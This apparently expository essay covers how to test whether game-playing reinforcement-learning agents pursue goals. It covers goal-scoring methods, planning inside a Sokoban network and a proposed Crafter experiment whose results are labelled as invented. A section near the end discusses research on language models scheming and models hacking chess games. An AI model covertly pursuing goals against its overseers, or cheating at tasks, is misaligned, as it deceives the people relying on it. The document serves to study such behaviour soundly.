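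That makes the failure in Craftax more informative, but Bush and colleagues looked for moves that might be many steps away, whereas the Craftax probes tested only for the next event of each kind. A fairer test for goals in Craftax would use moments when the agent's choice can't be predicted from the observation alone, such as when the agent stands halfway between a cow and a tree.

The concentration of each "goal" in a few transplanted weights may also be a product of the method. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, where they recovered over 95 percent of a retrained language model's performance by copying about 0.01 percent of its weights. With one common training algorithm, such small transplants worked only if they had penalized changes to the weights during retraining. The Craftax study also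 penalized these changes heavily.

The agent's behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right either. The agent may not need a plan to bring wood and coal to a crafting table and make a torch. The memoryless Crafter networks completed longer chains of actions by reacting to the inventory strip, and this agent also had 50 million steps to practise. The author's interpretation fits all the results and requires the fewest assumptions, but the results would also fit a flexible drive for coal that retraining strengthened.

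The study reports how much of the new reward each agent earned, but not what else it did. It would be useful to know whether the cow hunter still made pickaxes and mined iron, though neither has much to do with cows, and whether the coal gatherer could get past an unfamiliar obstacle to reach coal.

### Does quick retraining show a drive?

The Craftax agent's retraining took a twentieth as many steps as its original training. An agent that knows how to find and hit things will learn to hunt cows quickly, whether or not it had any drive to hunt them, so the short retraining does not show that the agent already had a drive to seek cows or coal.

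When the goal changed, the rewards of Brown and Young's agents often dropped and then quickly recovered, even though the agents had never before been rewarded for reaching the new object. They could already navigate a maze and only had to learn which object to go to.

Some agents can pursue a new reward without retraining. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes behavioural foundation models, agents that learn from experience without rewards and can immediately produce a nearly optimal policy when given a reward function. One kind does this with a form of successor representation. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) presents a way to improve such policies with a little practice. An agent like this could start hunting cows as soon as they became valuable, even if it had no earlier drive to do so.

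Useful knowledge can survive without the old policy. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), agents first explored out of curiosity or a similar motive. For some tests, including ones in Craftax, the researchers then discarded the policy and kept only the world model and stored experience. The same step would help test for drives. If a new policy trained on the old world model learns to hunt cows as fast as the original agent does, the speed comes from knowledge of the game.

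A behaviour that disappears during retraining is just as ambiguous. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm that could already do the last two of four tasks to do all four in order. While learning the first two, it forgot the last two, and it ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. When it kept rehearsing its old skills, it completed all four tasks in 80 percent of attempts. An agent retrained to hunt cows may likewise stop making pickaxes because it has forgotten how.

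The speed at which a behaviour returns doesn't show whether it was a drive or a memorized sequence, because an agent has to try an action to learn that it is rewarded. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, the researchers restored the original rule of the card Forgotten Ritual after the agent had stopped taking it. The agent declined the card all 156 times it was offered. Recovery began only when the game happened to put copies in the agent's hand, and the agent took 400 to 500 million decisions to return to half its former rate of taking the card, more than ten times as long as it had taken to drop it.

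A fairer test of retraining speed would compare two items that are equally easy to collect and that the agent has handled equally often, only one of which was useful in the first stage. If both became equally valuable in the second stage and the agent took up the previously useful one sooner, skill alone could not explain the difference. The tester should also record which item the frozen agent goes to before the second stage begins, because the new reward will also shape its preference after that.

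## Scoring whether a goal explains the behaviour

Most of the tests so far produce one result per trial, such as which object the agent reached. Two methods get more information from each trial by using the agent's choice of action at every step. Each takes a trajectory, the recorded list of what the agent observed and did, and calculates how well a candidate goal would have predicted it.

### Agents and devices

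*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that we explain some things by their mechanism and others by what they want. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. Saying that a Go program wants to win is far shorter than listing its network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because both kinds of description are about equally short.

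The method compares two sets of explanations. A device is a fixed rule that turns observations into actions. What Orseau and colleagues call an agent is a goal combined with a planner that works out the best actions for reaching it. Each set gives the trajectory τ a probability, averaged over its members:

p_goal(τ) = Σ w(u) · p(τ | u)

p_device(τ) = Σ w(d) · p(τ | d)

Here u is a candidate goal, d is a candidate rule, and the weights w in each set add up to 1. If both sets start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

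P(goal | τ) = p_goal(τ) / (p_goal(τ) + p_device(τ))

Real agents make mistakes, so the planner takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. Because ε is unknown, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. If exactly one action is best at each of T steps and the agent always takes it, the probability of its actions is (1 − ε)ᵀ, which averages to 1/(T + 1).

In the experiments, a person steered a triangle around a small grid with four balloons, which were the candidate goals. The devices could react only to the kind of cell ahead and their own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible actions in each, or about 280 trillion possible rules.

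Suppose the triangle moves 20 steps to the right along a corridor, with an empty cell ahead each time and one of the balloons at the far end. Under the goal explanation, this path has a probability of 1/4 × 1/21 = 1/84. Under the device explanation, 20 identical reactions to the same situation have a probability of 1/1,771, so the odds are 21 to 1 in favour of a goal. If the tester had listed 400 candidate goals, still with only one in that direction, the same path would have a probability of 1/8,400 under the goal explanation, and the odds would be nearly 5 to 1 in favour of a device.

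The table shows the scores for six recorded paths. Each score is −ln p, so lower is better. A score one point lower multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Device score | Goal score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | goal |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | goal |
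| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | goal |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, slightly |

The fifth path is relevant to survival games, where an agent may stop searching for iron and go to drink. Orseau and colleagues scored this path with a version of the goal explanation that lets the goal change, with a probability that shrinks as the path gets longer. When the goal could not change, the goal explanation scored 92.1, which was worse than the device explanation.

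In the last row, guessing at random between the four actions would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either explanation's score. "Device" fits better than the other explanation, but both fit badly, so we can't conclude that the triangle was following a rule.

### The old goal and the moved start

Langosco and colleagues used this method to define goal misgeneralization exactly. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the goal mixture than under the device mixture. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. The trajectories came from simple scripts written to imitate different kinds of policy, rather than from trained networks.

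| Path | Goal score | Device score | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the usual goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old goal position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized path, but from a moved start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the policy takes the shortest route to the wrong place. The goal explanation leads by 15.9 points, so the odds are about 8 million to one and the probability of 0.9999 in the table is truncated. In the third row, the policy moves at random for up to 50 steps unless it comes across its old path, which it then follows. The device explanation leads by 3 points in the printed scores, which would give a probability of 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047. But those scores are rounded, and a lead of 2.63 points gives the 0.0674 in the table.

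Predicting fifty random moves among four actions by blind guessing would give a penalty of 50 × ln 4 = 69.3 points, almost exactly the device score. So the method shows that the policy isn't heading anywhere in particular, but it doesn't identify the memorized path.

From the original start, a memorized shortest path and a search for the goal produce the same moves, so the score couldn't have distinguished them there either.

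The devices also see only one cell ahead and cannot track time, so the set includes neither long memorized sequences nor the routine "cow in view, so approach and strike". A Crafter agent with that routine would walk straight to the cow, and the method would probably attribute a goal to it. A high probability of a goal is evidence against such routines only if the tester has added them to the device set.

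### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses random guessing as the baseline instead of devices. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than this baseline an observer can predict the agent's behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function U.

The observer needs a model of imperfect pursuit. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. When the agent can see the full state of the game, these policies have the form

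π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is roughly the utility to expect after taking action a in state s. With β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. The score is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ]

where k is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the steps, and the average is over the behaviour of the agent's own policy π.

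Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting model does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the score, which is the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The score is 0.37 for 90 percent, 0.02 for 60 percent and zero for 50 percent.

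A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. An agent that has learned to avoid poisonous cows could therefore score as high for "reach a cow" as one that hunts them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance, and a devaluation test would need this change.

When the tester doesn't know the utility function, the method searches a class of them and keeps the highest score. The class could be every function of a chosen variable, such as the food level. The experiments used a small neural network that gave each square of a map a utility.

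The map was CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a goal in one corner, a row of cliff squares that cost 10 points each, and wind that sometimes pushes the player towards them. The researchers replaced a growing share of a good policy's actions with random ones:

| Share of random actions | MEG for the game's own reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
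| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. But the first column is already low at 10 percent, whereas the optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. This is probably because random actions near the cliff lose so much reward that the policy's average drops sharply, and the model with the same low average reward is much more random than the policy. The score can therefore understate how purposeful an agent is in a dangerous place.

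An easy goal also lowers the score. Enlarging the goal from one square to three reduced the optimal policy's score for the game's reward from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies do well with the larger goal and success is therefore weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing it. A food test therefore works better in scenes where an aimless agent would seldom eat.

### Food and pickaxes

To score the goal "obtain food", a tester could fence off a small part of a Crafter world, put a ripe plant behind a stone wall and leave out the cows. This scene is small enough for a search program to find the quickest way to eat and the best next action at each point.

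Suppose the quickest way takes 12 steps with one best action at each, and the agent takes the best action at 11 of its first 12 steps. Crafter has 17 actions. Averaging over ε as before, the probability of this record under the goal "food" is 1/16 × 1/13 × 1/12 = 1/2,496, a score of 7.8. If the tester also lists nine other goals with equal weight, the score rises to 10.1. The cow routine makes no prediction here because its cue is absent. Treating all its actions as equally likely gives a score of 12 × ln 17 = 34. The goal explains the record much better than the cow routine, but another routine, "plant in view, so dig towards it", might explain it equally well. The tester would have to list that routine too and then build a scene where it fails.

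With MEG, the tester would assign a utility of 1 to eating and 0 to everything else, then compare the MEG score with the scores for other targets, such as standing on grass. The tester could score "obtain a pickaxe" the same way, with a utility of 1 when a pickaxe appears in the inventory.

A high score for the pickaxe wouldn't show that the pickaxe is the agent's final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect an end only through some means, the agent scores at least as high for the means as for the end, provided that the search covers every utility function over each. An agent that makes pickaxes only to mine diamonds can therefore score just as high for pickaxes as for diamonds. If the pickaxe is only a means, its score should drop sharply on levels where the agent can see that the pickaxe is useless.

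The first obstacle to using either method outside small scenes is computation, because both need the best or nearly best actions for every candidate goal. CliffWorld has only 40 squares, and the player sees all of them. A Crafter player can carry from zero to nine of each of six materials and stand on any of up to 4,096 cells, which makes about 4 billion combinations before counting the terrain, the animals, the tools and the player's hunger.

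A tester could train a separate network to pursue each candidate goal and use its actions as the standard, but the score would then partly depend on that network's tendencies and weaknesses. When the utility function is unknown, a search over possible functions may miss the one that scores highest, so the result is only a lower bound. In CliffWorld with the single goal square, for example, the search reached an average of 34.3, although the game's own reward scored 37.8.

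The second obstacle is the list of candidate goals. On Langosco and colleagues' grid, listing every square guaranteed that the old goal position was included. Crafter has no such complete list. If "food" is missing, an agent that hunts cows may get a high score for "grassland" because cows live there. The list can also be too broad. If it includes the agent's own actions as possible targets, any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because it could be pursuing a goal of doing exactly what it does.

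### Too many explanations fit

That last case illustrates the main objection to all such scoring. A finite record of behaviour fits any number of goals, including one invented afterwards that rewards precisely the recorded moves. It also fits a lookup table that pairs each situation in the record with the action the agent took. More data of the same kind don't help, because if two goals imply the same actions throughout, both give the record the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged.

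Orseau and colleagues consider a natural response, which is to prefer short explanations. Each goal or rule would get a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that describes it. But a device can contain a planner, so any goal-seeker can be rewritten as a device by adding the planner's code. This lengthens the program by a fixed number of bits, however complicated the goal is.

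Penalizing devices for computing time lowers the score of a device that imitates a goal-seeker by doing the planning itself. But goal-seekers still plan without a penalty, so everything may then look like a goal-seeker. Orseau and colleagues suggest squaring the penalty on goals to offset this. The result depends on how these penalties are set, and they call their definition of agency relative.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from inside the network. The corridor example supports this if it means that every score depends on which explanations the tester lists. But a tester usually has a narrower question, such as whether this agent will still get food when there are no cows. If two explanations fit the agent's earlier behaviour but predict different things in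 that scene, running it can show that one of them is wrong.

The first reply is therefore to test more varied distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from 2016 work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. Some goals differ only in how they are written, such as when one is the other multiplied by ten, and no experiment can or needs to separate them. Others would lead to different behaviour on a level that the tester hasn't built yet. A lookup table compiled from the old levels has no entry for a new one, so it can't predict what the agent will do there. As in the maze experiments, the tester has to name the goal before the trial.

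Arghal and colleagues describe the conditions under which such experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal: the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalizes perfectly, and the tester can design the environments. Game agents don't meet these conditions. An unskilled agent fails levels for reasons unrelated to its goal, and there is always another possible goal that predicts different behaviour only on untested levels. The tester can rule out specific alternative goals one at a time, but can't prove that a particular goal is the right one.

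The second reply is that a network has limited storage. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 1.29 million weights trained on 900,000 levels of the box-pushing puzzle. The median solution takes 30 moves, so storing 30 moves per level at two bits each would take 54 million bits. The weights, at 32 bits each, hold about 41 million bits, and some of that capacity is needed to recognize the board. So a complete list of separate solutions wouldn't fit.

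This isn't a proof, because similar levels could share entries. It also only counts against explanations that take up a lot of space. A few hundred triggered routines take up very little, and they are the more serious alternative explanation for a Crafter agent's behaviour.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The third reply is to look inside the network. Sokoban suits this because one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these studies use a DRC network, which updates its memory several times before each move. They learned from rewards for solving levels, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure.

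Bush and colleagues, whose probes could read future box pushes from such a network, required a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and act on them. To test whether the agent acted on its plans, they made levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the network's activity so that its plan followed the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box along it in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

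When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the plan they read from its network became a more accurate prediction of its later actions.

The agent seems to create such pauses on its own. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes walked in a loop early in a level without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. On hard levels, the accuracy of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during the loops, compared with 0.60 at similar moments outside them. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early loops disappeared.

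Both scoring methods would count steps in these loops as mistakes because a perfect planner wouldn't need them. The agent would then lose points for behaviour that helps it solve the level. For example, a Crafter agent that hesitates in front of an unfamiliar wall might be marked down even if the pause helps it.

Researchers disagreed at first about how the network plans. Bush and colleagues saw it extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and drop routes that turned out to be blocked. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compared the values of several plans, though they had low confidence in this result.

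Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found parts of the network that mark, for each square, the direction in which a box will leave it. These marks form paths, which other connections lengthen square by square. If a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. Where two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This selection between alternative paths supports Bush and colleagues' reading. The researchers also found the main components in four other networks they had trained separately.

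The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after the researchers made the connections that lengthen paths 1.4 times as strong. A lookup table can't explain this result.

Examining the agent's internals also showed that its tendency to take short routes is a by-product of how it plans. A score based on behaviour would have counted "use few steps" as a goal, since the agent usually takes short routes and training penalized every step. But the internal signals that mark its paths don't reflect their length. The agent favours short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

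None of this shows that Crafter agents plan. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a small version of Pac-Man and in another type of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Hasty moves have severe consequences in Sokoban, whereas an agent can do fairly well in Crafter by simply reacting to the screen. The Sokoban plans also don't separate means from ends, because the agent earned a point for every box it put on a target.

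### Judging an agent by its own map

Older scores mix up an agent's goal with its competence, and newer work tries to separate them. Arghal and colleagues mention a 2025 measure by Tom Everitt and colleagues that rates a language model's pursuit of a goal relative to its capabilities, so the score itself controls for capability.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the mistakes of a maze-solving language model make sense given its internal representation of the maze. They trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was blurred but showed the model and the goal in roughly the right positions. Of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze, an average of 58 percent were optimal in the reconstructed one.

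Some of that agreement is luck, because a wrong move in one maze has a fair chance of being right in another. The share ranged from 88 percent in fairly open mazes to 37 percent in the densest. Overall, the reconstructed map predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real maze did, perhaps because the researchers had to pick one goal square when the probe had marked several.

The same check would help when a hungry Crafter agent walks past the walled plant. If a probe shows that the network represents the plant as ordinary grass, the agent has failed to recognise the plant, and the trial doesn't count against a drive for food. If the network represents both the plant and the wall, and the agent has dug through such walls for coal, it is more likely that the agent lacks the drive.

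## Combining the tests in one experiment on a Crafter agent

No single test separates all four explanations, so a tester has to run several on the same agent. The illustrative experiment below combines published methods to find out why a trained Crafter agent eats cows. Nobody has run it, and the results at the end are invented.

### An agent that earns nothing for eating

The tester removes Crafter's rewards for eating a cow and eating a plant, and leaves the other 20 achievements at one point each. The agent still earns points for collecting a sapling and planting it, so planting one is not evidence of a drive for food.

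The tester also removes the rewards and penalties for changes in health. Otherwise the agent might walk into lava rather than go hungry, as Naderi and colleagues' agent often did. A penalty for dying, such as the 10 points in *CrafterDojo*, would prevent that but spoil this experiment, because an agent that kept eating after its last achievement might only be avoiding the penalty. Without the health rewards and penalties, the agent gains nothing by dying and needs food only to survive long enough to unlock its remaining achievements.

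The agent sees a checklist of the 20 achievements, and the episode ends when it has ticked them all. Training episodes start with a random food level and a random part of the list already ticked, which gives the network practice in using both. The discount factor is 0.99, as in both of those studies. This makes a point earned 100 steps later worth 0.37 points now, so an agent that starts hungry has good reason to eat.

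In the training worlds, islands in the lakes sometimes hold coal but never cows. The agent can therefore learn to cross water by placing stones on it, but it never practises this to get food.

The agent can use the same kind of network that *CrafterDojo* used to generate its demonstrations. That network has a memory, takes the game's state as input instead of an image, and is trained with PPO. *CrafterDojo*'s agents reached near-perfect scores in about 10 hours on one graphics card.

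### Six scenes

Every scene takes place on a map that is new to the agent. A cow stands three or four cells away on one side and a crafting table on the other. The agent has a pickaxe, a stone and a piece of wood. Its food level is zero and its health is 3. The list has two unticked items: a wooden sword, which the agent can make at the table, and the diamond, which is out of view. The agent has to eat soon, or it will starve before it finds a diamond.

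The tester then makes three changes, separately and in combination:

- The cow moves to an island, behind two cells of water.
- The food level goes up to full, where eating adds nothing.
- The diamond is ticked on the list, so that only the sword is left.

In the scenes with the diamond ticked, the agent can make the sword in about four steps, which ends the episode long before it could starve. Eating first would delay that last point by about a dozen steps and reduce its value by 11 percent (0.99¹² ≈ 0.89), so an agent that treats food as a means has a reason not to eat. If nothing were left to earn, it would have no reason to eat or to avoid eating, and the explanations would yield no particular prediction.

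The tester records whether the agent eats the cow within 50 steps.

| Explanation | Open ground | Across water | Food full | Food full, across water | Diamond ticked | Diamond ticked, across water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized sequence | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Triggered routine | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Subgoal held as a means | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Subgoal held for its own sake | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

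Every scene also needs a capability control.

| Scene | What it separates | Capability control |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | a memorized sequence from each of the other three | the agent makes the sword on the same maps |
| Across water | either kind of subgoal from a sequence and from a routine | the agent crosses when the table is on the island |
| Food full | a means or a sequence from a routine and from a subgoal held for its own sake | the agent eats on the same maps when its food is at zero |
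| Diamond ticked | the same pairs as "food full" | the agent leaves the table alone when the sword is ticked instead |
| Across water, with food full or the diamond ticked | a subgoal held for its own sake from each of the other three | the agent still crosses for the table in this state |

The control for the diamond scenes also guards against a false "yes". An agent that makes a second sword after the tester has ticked the sword is ignoring the list, so if it then eats with the diamond ticked, it may not have noticed that the diamond no longer counts.

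The routine in the table responds only to the sight of a cow. A routine that also checked the food level would behave like a planner when food is full, but it would still eat when the diamond is ticked on the list. A routine that checked both the food level and the list would match the planner in every open-ground scene. Only a scene with water would then distinguish the two, which is why the training worlds have no cows on islands.

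### Agents with known answers

Each row of predictions describes an idealized agent. The tester can build each of these agents and check whether it behaves as its row predicts. If one doesn't, there is a mistake in the scenes or in the table.

The scripted replay repeats the actions recorded during a successful meal. With the same seed, the cow will wander the same way again, so the replay should work on the original map but fail on the new ones. If it succeeds there too, the scenes are too similar, perhaps because the cow always stands to the west.

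The tester codes the triggered routine as a short list of reactions: approach and strike a visible cow, make a sword at a table, and cross water to reach coal or a table. The list has no rule for a cow on an island. The tester should also code the two more elaborate versions, which add the food level and the checklist to the cue.

The planner knows the rewards and the rules. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe a suitable method in *One Life to Learn*, built for a version of Crafter whose whole state can be inspected and edited. They wrote two plans in code for each of three tasks, such as attacking two zombies at once or making a sword first, then ran each plan ten times in the real game and in a model of it and compared the rewards. Here the plans would be "eat, then make the sword", "make the sword, then eat" and "make the sword and leave the cow", each followed by a search for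 the diamond if it is still on the list. The planner tries each plan many times in copies of the current state and carries out the best.

A program inferred Khan and colleagues' model from a single episode of play. The model gave the best plan in all three tasks, but in a harder test it ranked the true next state first only 18.7 percent of the time, so the planner here should use the game's actual code. The planner still has one unfair advantage, because its copies of the game contain the whole map, including any diamonds. The tester can remove this advantage by redrawing everything outside the agent's view in each copy.

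The last agent on the list is rewarded for eating. *CrafterDojo* trained two agents in the same way, except that one also received a reward of 0.1 for each item it added to its inventory. Food was not among the items, but the same design can be used for it. The reward for eating a cow has to be larger than *CrafterDojo*'s 0.1, because eating before making the last sword reduces the agent's reward by 0.11. With a reward of 0.2 per cow, whatever the food level, the agent should eat in all three open-ground scenes.

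An agent rewarded for eating cows is less certain to cross the water to reach one. The reward makes eating worthwhile for its own sake, but training could still produce only a very reliable routine. If no rewarded agent ever crosses for a cow, the water scenes are too hard to reveal a drive that training did produce, and the tester needs an easier obstacle.

A further group of agents could train in a world without hunger. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) removed Crafter's survival requirements, though it did so because they made the game too hard for current agents. Food has never been useful to an agent trained this way, so if it strikes cows as often as the others do, their usefulness as food can't be the reason. The agent might, for example, have learned to strike anything that moves because killing a zombie earns a point.

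### Anecdotes and controls

Criticism of research on language models supports using such an elaborate experiment to find out why an agent hits a cow. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on whether language models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals that conflict with what people want. It argues that much of this research relies on anecdotes and lacks hypotheses and control conditions, and compares it to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

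The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers noted the most impressive signs without asking how often such combinations would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Terrace also suggested that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted, a mundane explanation that nobody had ruled out.

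Summerfield and colleagues find the same gap in a study of language models that cheat at chess. The study's definition of a hack included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad move would look the same. Summerfield and colleagues recommend giving a count with every anecdote, using control conditions, stating in advance what would count as evidence, and preregistering the analysis.

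The criticism also applies to some work on game agents. Like the "water bird" anecdote, Hafner's report that DreamerV2 grew saplings to secure its food supply gives a striking observation and an appealing explanation, but no comparison that could have refuted the explanation.

Some questions, however, need only one example. A single crossing refutes the claim that an agent never crosses water for a cow. It also shows that the agent can cross, as long as the sequence of moves is too long to be luck. Controls become essential for establishing what an agent tends to do. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but they point out that a tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only a pattern can show which. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) discusses the same distinction and calls for more evidence of propensity,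 but maintains that existing research points to behaviours worth worrying about.

A drive is a tendency, so the criticism applies here. Summerfield and colleagues also concede that AI models change so quickly that waiting for every control may mean publishing too late. That reason hardly applies to a Crafter agent that trains overnight.

### How many episodes

Suppose the agent has full food and never crosses the water in 300 episodes. The true rate need not be zero. A behaviour with rate p fails to appear in n independent episodes with probability

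(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.05 with n = 300 gives p ≈ 0.01, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 percent. This limit is approximately 3/n. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the same approximation for drug trials in which no patient had a given side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that the drug can't cause it.

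Small samples can easily miss rare behaviours, such as VPT dropping its logs. A behaviour that occurs once in 500 episodes has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in 100 episodes (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82), and it takes about 1,500 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. This hardly matters for the main comparison, because the explanations predict either "nearly always" or "nearly never", and 300 episodes are enough to estimate even a 50 percent rate to within 6 percentage points.

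Some rare meals will be accidents, because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. An action with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step will occur in about 5 percent of 50-step episodes. Always taking the most probable action would prevent this, but it can leave the agent walking back and forth forever, and it isn't how the agent behaved in training. A better check is to return to a point ten steps before an unexpected meal and let the agent continue 20 times, sampling new actions each time. If the agent eats in most of these runs, the original meal was not an accident.

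The tester should also run a random agent through every scene, because it will sometimes eat by chance when a cow is already in view.

### How many training runs

Three hundred episodes from one trained network can't show whether a second training run would produce different habits. Naderi and colleagues trained each of their agents once, *CrafterDojo* ran four seeds for each reward, and Hafner ran ten for each method.

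The same formula applies, with training runs in place of episodes. If all ten networks behave alike, up to 26 percent of further runs could still behave differently, at 95 percent confidence. With four networks the figure is 53 percent, and with one it is 95 percent, so a single run provides almost no evidence about the training method.

Pooling the episodes hides differences between networks. If nine networks never cross the water when full and the tenth always does, the pooled rate is 10 percent, although no network crosses at that rate. The tester should calculate a rate for each network and compare the ten rates.

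Ten runs each of the main agent, the rewarded agent and the agent without hunger would take about 300 hours on one graphics card, or under two weeks. The tests would add very little time. Running ten networks for 300 episodes in each of six scenes takes at most 900,000 steps, while *CrafterDojo* trained each of its agents for 10 billion steps.

### Strange scenes and predictions made beforehand

An agent may also behave differently just because a scene is unfamiliar. It has never seen a cow on an island, and it will rarely have seen a list on which the diamond is ticked and the wooden sword isn't. The controls are designed to be equally unfamiliar. The agent has never seen a table on an island either, so if it crosses to reach the table but not the cow, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the difference.

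Before the experiment, the tester writes down the table of predictions, the 50-step limit and what counts as "yes" and "no". "Yes" could mean that the agent eats at least 80 percent as often as it passes the capability control, and "no" could mean that it eats at most 10 percentage points more often than the random agent. Anything in between counts as neither. The tester should also decide in advance how to count deaths, because an agent that walks into lava before eating the cow could be mistaken for one that chose not to eat it.

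Fixing the plan in advance matters more as the number of tests grows. With six independent scenes and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26 percent.

Naderi and colleagues used a form of this for their Crafter agent. For each concept, they wrote down how they expected the network to rank edited scenes by predicted future reward. For food, they expected a visible cow to raise the predicted reward more when the agent had no food and only 2 health points than in three other scenes, where food, health or both were full. This ordering held in 83 percent of 9,692 cases. It would have held in at most 25 percent if each of the four scenes had been equally likely to rank first.

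That is good evidence about the network's estimate but not about the agent's behaviour. All the cases also came from five steps before the agent ate a cow, when it may already have been heading for it. In the experiment here, the tester chooses the scenes without knowing what the agent will do in them.

### Reading a mixed result

Suppose three of the ten networks give the invented results below. The last row shows the number of crossings when the crafting table was on the island, and the other rows show meals per 300 episodes. All three networks also passed the checklist control.

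| Scene | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 288 | 290 | 286 |
| Food full | 279 | 281 | 277 |
| Diamond ticked | 274 | 270 | 276 |
| Across water | 9 | 258 | 262 |
| Food full, across water | 6 | 14 | 255 |
| Diamond ticked, across water | 8 | 243 | 251 |
| Control: table across water | 276 | 271 | 279 |

On open ground, the three agents behave the same way. They eat on new maps, when they are full, and when the diamond no longer counts. These results rule out a memorized sequence and show that neither a full stomach nor the diamond's loss of value stops the agents from hunting a nearby cow. A triggered routine would produce the same three results, so they don't show that the agents want food for its own sake.

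Network A has a routine. It crosses water to reach the table in 92 percent of episodes but to reach a cow in only 3 percent, even when it is starving, so it has the skill but doesn't use it to get food. The tester can't conclude that A would fail at every other obstacle, because it may have other routines for obstacles it has met on the way to cows.

Network C's behaviour fits a subgoal held for its own sake. One more check is necessary, because C might cross water for anything it usually collects. The tester can put a tree on the island when the agent has no use for more wood. If C crosses for the tree too, the result is not specific to food.

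Network B matches none of the rows. On open ground it eats even when full, like an agent with a routine. When the cow is across water, it pursues the cow only when hungry, like an agent that treats food as a means. One network can contain both a reaction to nearby cows and a more flexible pursuit that takes over when the reaction fails.

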